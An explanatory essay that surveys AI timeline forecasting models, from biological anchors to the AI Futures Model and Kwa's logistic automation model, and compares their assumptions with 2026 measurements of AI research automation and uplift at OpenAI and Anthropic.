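Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train, rather than run, a brain-like system. If the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person uses about 10²⁴ operations in the first 30 years of life. Repeating evolution might take 10⁴¹. Cotra put most weight on estimates between these extremes, projected the growth of effective compute, and reached a median of 2050 for transformative AI. Even if effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take 17 years to go from the lowest requirement to the highest, so the date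 depended heavily on how Cotra weighted the estimates.

Epoch AI's 2023 model of transformative AI, the Direct Approach, bases its compute estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain. It estimates how much compute a language model needs before a judge can't tell its writing from a person's over a text as long as, for example, a scientific paper. Each token gives an ideal judge evidence equal to the language model's reducible loss. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln(100), or about 4.6, units of evidence. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25, so the judge could identify its writing as a machine's in fewer than 20 tokens.

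To pass for a person over 10,000 tokens before an ideal judge, a model would need a reducible loss of 4.6/10,000, or 0.00046. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154, that takes about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Human judges are far from ideal, and if they need 50 times as much text, the requirement falls to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The scaling law is fitted to data, but the factor of 50 is a guess, and it changes the answer by 11 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI treated the result as an upper bound because an AI might do a scientist's work without imitating a scientist's prose perfectly.

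### From a threshold to gradual automation

Cotra's report and the Direct Approach each predict when AI crosses one threshold. Tom Davidson's 2023 model also covers the period before that threshold, when AI can do only part of the work. Davidson divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of them and automating all of them. His best guess was that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and that the gap was 10,000-fold, which puts 20% automation at 10³² FLOP.

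The gap matters because partial automation speeds up research. As AI takes over tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster, effective compute grows faster, and AI can take over more tasks. If effective compute grew tenfold a year without this feedback, crossing Davidson's gap would take four years, and the feedback shortens that time.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted full automation in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated inputs the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This revision tests only the inputs, because nobody has yet observed the whole gap between partial and full automation.

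Epoch AI's GATE (2025) puts a similar mechanism inside a model of the whole economy. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. With its median settings, GATE projects full automation in 2034, but it still takes the compute requirement from the brain-based method. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that these models work well after AI has fully automated its own research.

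### How the AI Futures Model sets its requirement

The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, replaces the brain with METR's time horizons. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model finds the effective compute this requires as follows:

1. It estimates how effective compute has grown and matches it with the time horizons of released models, which gives the horizon as a function of effective compute.
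2. It extends this curve to a horizon that the forecaster considers long enough for an Automated Coder.
3. It can add a further gap in effective compute, in case reaching that horizon is not enough.
4. It fits an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve has to match the estimated current uplift and reach 100% at the requirement.

The S-curve levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% at a finite amount of compute. After the Automated Coder arrives, the horizon no longer drives the results. Progress then depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

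Two of the model's developers chose very different horizons for the second step. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was three years of human work at 80% reliability, and Eli Lifland's was about 125 years. Horizons this long are meant to allow for project-specific knowledge, which benchmark tasks don't require. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that either figure was "complete overkill" for automating coding to the point where experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was overkill.

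The gap between benchmarks and real work is a reason for some allowance in forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that task horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long when extrapolated from capability scores as those OpenAI found in its own research work. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

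### Does each doubling get easier?

How much the required horizon matters depends on whether later doublings come faster or slower. The table uses a starting 80% horizon of one hour, a first doubling that takes four months, and a work-year of 2,000 hours.

| Length of each later doubling | Time to reach one work-year (11 doublings) | Time to reach 125 work-years (18 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
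| The same | 3.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 10% longer than the last | 6.2 years | 15.2 years |

The disagreement between one year and 125 years makes a difference of only six months in the top row, but nine years in the bottom row. In the top row, even an infinite number of doublings would take just 3.3 years.

The AI Futures Model applies this setting to effective compute instead of calendar time, but the effect is similar, so this setting alone can shift the forecast date for the Automated Coder by two decades. In December 2025, switching to a steady exponential delayed Kokotajlo's date by five years, to 2034. Also assuming a four-month doubling time moved it up to 2030.

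The argument for ever-faster doublings of the task horizon is that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length. Under steady exponential growth, some tasks would always be too long for the model, so the horizon must reach infinity at some finite date, either gradually or in a sudden jump.

A commenter on the model's launch post objected that this argument concerns only how capability translates into hours. Suppose forecasters had expected a ten-year horizon at the level of capability the Automated Coder needs. If the horizon rises faster than they expected, models will reach a ten-year horizon sooner, but at a lower level of capability. The Automated Coder won't arrive any sooner unless a ten-year horizon was the right requirement. Lifland answered that a very long horizon would be direct evidence of an Automated Coder. That is reasonable for a horizon that METR has measured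 on realistic tasks, but much less so for one that a forecaster has extrapolated far beyond any existing task.

Another commenter questioned whether to use effective compute at all, because trends in technology are often straighter against calendar time. Moore's law, for example, tracks time slightly better than it tracks cumulative investment in semiconductors. Kokotajlo asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a massive one would break it. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared time and cumulative production as predictors of cost across 62 technologies and found that cumulative production was slightly better. The difference was small because production usually grows exponentially with time.

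### Revisions to the AI Futures Model

Changes to a model's structure can matter as much as new data. The AI Futures Project had published an earlier model with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the earlier model predicted a "superhuman coder" (somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder) in January 2027, while the December model predicted one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

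- About two years came from a smaller effect of early automation, partly because the old model had a bug and ignored that improvements get harder to find.
- Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year.
- Counting the compute used for experiments added another year.
- New parameter estimates added the remaining year.

In 2026, new evidence moved the forecast dates back towards the present. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Raising his doubling time by half a month, to match Lifland's, delays the forecast date for the Automated Coder from June to October 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's reply to a reader.

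| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians make the forecasts look more precise than they are. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's 80% range in August as June 2027 to October 2070. Those dates are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

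By August, the developers had concluded that the time-horizon anchor had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They added two other ways to set the requirement, coding uplift and revenue, and gave coding uplift the most weight.

A simplified version of the uplift method has only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

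Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift was uncertain. The evidence he drew on ranged from 1.04-fold, the low end of a METR study, to 4-fold, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With his other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04-fold gives a forecast of spring 2030, and 4-fold gives September 2027.

The AI Futures Project notes that the leading developer's annualized revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster chooses a revenue level that seems right for a company with an Automated Coder and extends the trend to that level.

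Kokotajlo got similar dates from the horizon, uplift and revenue methods, and took this as some reason for confidence. I think it is a weak reason. He guessed the key inputs for all three, and the developers say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results first.

### The November surprise

METR's report on Anthropic's doubled pace of progress soon allowed an unexpected test of the model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

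They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In those, the median date was February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

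The filtered result deserves less trust than the extrapolations. The model gave less than a 4% chance to an event that then happened, so its structure may be wrong, and keeping only the few simulations that matched doesn't correct that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. The filtered date also depends on how fast the speed-up grew. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the predictions moved later.

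Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but disputes what follows from it. He argues that more compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's speed-up, in which case automation explains less of it. He also points out that METR studied only AI research. Other white-collar work may require data that developers can't easily collect, so AI might automate law or management long after it automates research. In the AI Futures Model, automating this other work is a further milestone on the same path.

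*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the latest takeoff version of the model to evaluate a proposal that companies wait before using a new frontier model for their own research. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse. That reasoning is easy to check without the forecasting model, but the exact number of days depends on all the forecasting model's guesses about automation.

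### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa considered the AI Futures Model too complex and too sensitive to the time horizon. In February 2026, METR published his alternative, which has 8 parameters instead of 33 and makes no use of horizons. It maps effective compute directly to the share of AI research that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^v)

Here f is the automated share, E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how fast automation rises. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa forecasts the date of 99% automation.

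The other half of the model describes how automation speeds up algorithmic progress:

yearly change in A = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is compute. L is the number of human researchers. The exponents α and ζ set the benefits of more labor and more compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labor as it would without automation.

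Labor has diminishing returns, however. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so multiplying labor by 100 multiplies research output by only about 2.6. Much of the model's acceleration comes from growing compute.

At the start of Kwa's model, algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Kwa assumes that AI could do 25–50% of AI research in January 2026. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the summary and mid-2032 later in the text. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times the research output.

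### A worked example of the logistic curve

The parameter v is easier to understand through odds. At 20% automation, the odds that AI can do a given task are 1 to 4, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. Going from 20% to 80% therefore multiplies the odds by 16. On a logistic curve, each order of magnitude of effective compute multiplies the odds by the same factor:

- If the rise from 20% to 80% takes two orders of magnitude, each order multiplies the odds by 4.
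- If it takes four orders, each one multiplies the odds by only 2.

At 99% automation the odds are 99 to 1. Going from 50% automation, where the odds are even, to 99% takes 3.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first case, because 4^3.3 is about 99, and 6.6 in the second. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each order of magnitude takes a year. The table assumes that automation reaches 50% in January 2027.

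| Share automated | If 20% to 80% takes two orders | If 20% to 80% takes four orders |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | January 2026 | January 2025 |
| 50% | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| 80% | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| 90% | August 2028 | March 2030 |
| 99% | April 2030 | August 2033 |
| 99.9% | December 2031 | December 2036 |

The two forecasts differ by one year at 80% automation and by more than three at 99%. Both slopes lie within the range Kwa considered plausible, in which going from 20% to 80% automation takes between 1.8 and 5.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, going from 50% to 99% would take 4.7 years in the first forecast and 9.5 in the second. In Kwa's full model, automation also speeds up algorithmic progress, which would shorten both times.

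Forecasters could estimate the slope from past automation, but small errors in the early figures can move the forecast by many years. Suppose AI could do 20% of AI research in January 2025, and effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate. If the share was 50% a year later, the odds (the automated share divided by the rest) are quadrupling each year, and the share would reach 99% in spring 2029. If it was 37.5%, the 99% date would be late 2031, and if it was 25%, late 2045. Kwa's own range for January 2026 is 25% to 50%.

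### Criticisms of Kwa's model

One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought the output gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. The developer also doubted that measuring uplift would give much narrower forecasts than time horizons do, because there was so little evidence about current uplift or its trend. Kwa replied that guessing at uplift was at least more direct than guessing what a 125-year horizon means.

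Another reader extended the model to allow for stronger bottlenecks between tasks, which economists often consider crucial. This delayed 99% automation by only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth in compute mattered more. Kwa chose a logistic curve because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0% and 100%, and because it seemed natural that each gain in capability would automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. If the last few percent of AI research is unusually hard, or depends on data that more compute can't supply, the real curve could flatten well before 99%.

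The model also treats research taste and coding as one skill. Its dates could therefore be too late if superhuman taste greatly speeds up research, or too early if taste is much harder to automate than coding.

Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In his model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. The sensitivity analysis varies only the model's parameters, so it can't show how a different automation curve would change the forecast. Kwa wanted to test the model on earlier data, but there was too little automation before 2025 to do so.

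### Which numbers rest on data?

Both models base the current growth of compute mostly on data, but compute growth in the 2030s is a projection. Estimates of the recent doubling time of task horizons depend partly on which years a forecaster includes. Kokotajlo, for example, suspected in December 2025 that companies had temporarily sped up the trend by scaling up reinforcement learning at a rate they couldn't sustain.

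Estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth and the current level of uplift rest on some evidence, but they differ by large factors. Estimates of research taste have less evidence to support them. The AI Futures Project revised some of its taste parameters in August after seeing an unpublished evaluation, and it used a survey with 12 responses to check how taste varies among human researchers.

The numbers used to convert effective compute into automation are based mainly on judgment. Nobody has measured how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, whether later doublings get easier, or how much effective compute separates 20% automation from 80%. Kwa suggests estimating the slope of automation against effective compute by repeating uplift studies over time, or by giving older models the work that people now give to newer ones. The second method would be especially useful because it could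 show how much work each earlier model could have done, which nobody measured at the time.

Effective compute has become a less certain input to these models. The August version of the AI Futures Model shows scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by default and assumes that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of points. Its developers write that the idea of a single quantity of training compute determining capability "seems increasingly fraught".

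The modelers acknowledge that many parameters are "intuitive guesses" but argue that a forecaster without a model makes the same guesses without stating them. An explicit model lets a critic change one assumption and see how much the forecast date moves. For example, when the AI Futures Model's developers noticed that the earlier version ignored diminishing returns to research, they could correct it and estimate the effect in years.

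A precise-looking distribution can hide from readers that it rests on guesses, even when those guesses are stated explicitly. The developers also adjust the model's output when making their own forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and shortages of data, and Kokotajlo moved his back by a year. They published the figures before and after these adjustments, so readers can see how much of each forecast came from the model.

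## Observed automation inside AI companies and in software work

By 2026, AI agents were doing enough of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic for people to check forecasters' guesses about automation against practice. The companies' figures are hard to combine, though, because they describe four different things:

- Unaided completion is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without a person stepping in.
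- Delegation is the share of work that people hand to AI, however well it turns out.
- Uplift is how much more people get done with AI than they would without it.
- The pace of progress is how fast a company's models improve.

Even complete delegation can bring only a modest speedup. Suppose an agent tries a three-hour task, a researcher spends half an hour checking the result, and the researcher does the task by hand if the agent failed. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, and works 1.4 times as fast. The speedup would be 2.7 times at a success rate of 79%, and just 1.1 times at 25%.

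### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that agents in the company's own research organization completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but a 75% failure rate for inference coding, which means writing the software that runs finished models.

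OpenAI had described how it measures success in a September study, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The tasks were real requests from staff, not designed to be easy to score. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

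The September success rates also included tasks that people had helped with. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so those rates can't be compared directly with the unaided 46%.

Staff don't hand over a random sample of their work. OpenAI found that staff delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, though high-level planning still accounted for very little of the agents' output in August. If tasks of a given length also got harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. But researchers may keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong, which would make the agents look better than they are.

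### Why METR's horizons are so much longer

On METR's logistic curve, a public model with the 27-hour horizon reported in November should succeed on 79% of three-hour tasks if its slope β is 0.6, roughly the value for Claude Opus 4.6, or on 86% with GPT-5's slope of 0.815. Running the calculation backwards, a 46% success rate at three hours implies a 50% horizon of only about 2.3 to 2.5 hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure. (Naam's estimate of a 33-fold gap was for horizons at 80% success.)

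Part of the gap probably arises because METR bases its human times on newcomers, who are slower than a researcher who already knows OpenAI's code. If a job that takes that researcher three hours would take a newcomer 12, the prediction for the model with the lower slope falls from 79% to 62%. This difference would explain the whole gap only if the newcomer needed about 12 times as long as the researcher.

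The mix of tasks also matters, because agents did about as well on monitoring training runs as METR's curve predicts but much worse on inference code. Unlike METR's tasks, a researcher's request may leave out something that any colleague would know. Requiring agents to work unaided is also strict, since a researcher who steps in to save time may interrupt an agent that would eventually have succeeded. Finally, METR's 27 hours is for the best public models, while OpenAI's figure covers whatever agents its staff were using in October.

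The two sources agree much better on the rate of improvement. Going from 23% to 46% raises the odds of success 2.85-fold. On METR's curve, that corresponds to a horizon 5.7 times as long if β is 0.6, or 3.6 times as long if β is 0.815. Over seven months, the horizon would have doubled every 2.8 to 3.8 months, compared with METR's estimate of 3.6. The match may be partly luck, because this comparison uses only two data points and takes its slopes from other models. Still, it suggests that METR's trend is a better guide to how fast agents are improving at real research than to how long a task they can be trusted with.

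### Code that passes the tests

The standard for success can also differ between a benchmark and real work. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether an agent has fixed a bug from an open-source project. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, would reject roughly half of the passing fixes by recent agents. A model that passed the tests on 70% of the bugs would therefore produce an acceptable fix for about 35%.

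This discount would change time horizons drastically. If maintainers rejected half of all passing work, even a model that passed every test would succeed only 50% of the time whatever the task's length, so it would have no meaningful 50% horizon. The rejection rate probably varies by task, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how much a horizon depends on the definition of success.

METR's *Notes* warns in its summary against reading benchmark scores naively, but the warning covers only agents that get no further elicitation or human feedback. Human contributors can usually revise a rejected change, and agents might get more of their work accepted if they could too.

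### Ho's argument about horizons and jobs

Anson Ho of Epoch AI made a broader version of this argument in the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write billions of them, long after AI reached a one-hour horizon on software tasks. Some people may be slow to use the tools, but Ho gives three reasons that would apply even if everyone used them: horizons differ greatly between domains, many tasks need a much higher success rate than 50%, and the tasks in a job are hard to separate.

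The last reason explains how AI could do many of the tasks in a job without being able to take over the whole job. A person who writes an email often already knows the recipient, remembers a conversation from last week and has a view on what to leave out. Explaining all of that to an AI can take longer than writing the email.

Defenders of the *AI 2027* forecast reply that they already allow for the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and messy work, though they concede that their allowance may be too small. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that can handle open-ended engineering, which excludes one that can do only well-specified tasks. This answers the charge that they ignored the problem, but they still have to guess how long a task horizon an AI would need to meet their definition.

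OpenAI's results support Ho's points about domains and reliability, since agents were three times as successful at one kind of research work as at another. His argument is stronger against AI replacing whole jobs than against AI having large effects on research, because a company can speed up its researchers considerably with agents that still need checking.

### How much work people hand over

Delegation has grown quickly. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less total time than its staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and $2,400 by the November study.

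These figures measure inputs, and an agent can spend a whole workday on an approach that fails, or four agents may try the same thing. OpenAI also reports that researchers were running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but their available compute had grown as well. A more informal sign is that researchers were asking colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen.

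By the second quarter of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into production at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so companies have to provide direct evidence.

In September Anthropic went further and proposed regular disclosure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper sets out measures of how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on AI-led research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.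 Like Kwa's logistic curve, that forecast could be too early if the last part of the work is unusually hard to automate.

### From trials to surveys

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomized trial. In early 2025, METR gave 16 open-source developers real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took about 20% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models were from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is now of historical interest. The gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement still matters because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates.

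METR ran another trial in late 2025 and reported signs that newer models did speed developers up (METR, 2026), but by then the trial design had become unreliable. Developers who benefit most from AI are reluctant to work without it, so a trial tends to lose the people and tasks for which the effect is largest. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes it unclear how many hours to count towards each task.

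METR therefore turned to other evidence, including transcripts of its staff's sessions with coding agents and a survey of 349 technical workers. In the survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, which can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project barely needed one. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on how the question was worded.

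Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both were overstating the gain.

Surveys inside Anthropic have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. In a larger poll in March, the median reported gain in output was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that figure and suggests surveying employees who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means, even if they are not representative.

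### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. His note for METR starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person and treats research as a combination of coding and everything else:

U = M^β

U is the uplift, M is the increase in code output, and β is now the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, U is √8, or about 2.8.

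An obvious objection is that extra code may be of little use without more ideas and better judgment to go with it. Kwa's reply is that researchers would then have moved their time from coding to those other activities. They could have produced eight times the code in the remaining hours only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also have freed a great deal of time. His calculations show the two effects nearly canceling:

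| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Easily (elasticity 3) | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the coding share, which Kwa set at 50% for simplicity, though he said he was quite unsure of it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if β is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%.

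The new code may also be less valuable than the old. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the true increase is 4.4-fold. From that increase, Kwa estimates an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, using a version of his model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code. People may also be writing things they would not have bothered to write by hand, like the dashboard. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

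### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment measured how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

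On Anthropic's internal capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

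METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7-fold, the figure Lifland and colleagues used to test their forecasting model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it may not hold for more complicated work.

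Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that redactions were made and which findings depended on them. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not settle the matter. Mowshowitz points out that the redacted material includes the analysis behind METR's conclusion that no bottleneck was in sight.

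Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. Its August report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

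### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates that speedup in several steps, starting with how much faster methods have to improve. If better methods and extra training compute each normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

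Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of labor. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, she uses a range of 2-fold to 3-fold for the speed-up in methods, which implies a 4-fold to 9-fold uplift in labor. Because improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she arrives at a very rough estimate of 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

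This is four times Kwa's estimate, but the two conflict less than that gap suggests, because Kwa used data from the second quarter and counted only the gains from coding agents, while Cotra's figure covers all of a researcher's work in the fall, with newer models. Her result is also sensitive to the weight given to labor. Kwa quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labor an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5. With that exponent, improving methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take an uplift of about 5-fold to 7-fold, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

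### Which links in the feedback loop does this support?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links and asks what the assessment implies for each, to judge whether the pace will keep rising.

More capable models have to supply more research labor. Davidson thinks the evidence that they do has become much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in useful labor.

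The extra labor then has to increase total research effort, even if compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster. Some economists expect the scarcer input to limit overall progress. Davidson rules out the strongest form of that view because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in compute. A compute bottleneck could still appear later, a possibility he always considered more plausible. Progress might also slow if many of the best new methods work only at ever larger training scales.

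Finally, more research effort has to produce more capable models. Davidson raises his estimate for this link only a little. Some of the recent speed-up, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came because improvements were easier to find than expected. Anyone who doubts that AI caused much of the speed-up should put more weight on this link, since the speed-up then needs another explanation.

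Davidson concludes that the feedback loop may or may not accelerate progress once AI has automated AI research. Repeated measurements of researchers' uplift and the pace of progress would help show whether it does. If compute becomes the bottleneck, uplift should keep rising while the pace levels off.

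## How past extrapolations have fared

It is too early to know whether AI will keep accelerating its own development, but many forecasts made in 2025 can now be checked. Most predicted slower progress than actually occurred. Some predicted faster progress, including a few that were trying to correct earlier forecasts that had been too slow.

### The seven-month trend

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. November 2026 was 20 months later, so the trend implied:

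1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2 hours

METR's November measurements reached 27 hours, 3.7 times as long. Getting from 1 hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

The 27-hour horizon was measured on a newer and harder set of tasks, which weakens the comparison. But when METR changed its tasks in January 2026, most of the new estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). METR thinks the choice of tasks can often shift a horizon by a factor of two. Halving the 27 hours gives 13.5, which is still nearly double the prediction. The result would fit the seven-month trend only if the new tasks inflated horizons almost fourfold.

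Measured on the same January tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The seven-month trend predicted 3 hours for that month. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above the prediction.

The original study had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. As the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* points out, only six models supported that faster rate. Here is what each rate would have predicted, starting from one hour in March 2025:

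| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3 months | 102 hours |

An exponential curve with a doubling time near the middle of the faster range would therefore have done well. In March 2025, it was hard to know whether to trust six years of data or just the latest year or so, and choosing the longer record was reasonable but turned out badly.

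### Eighteen months of forecasts

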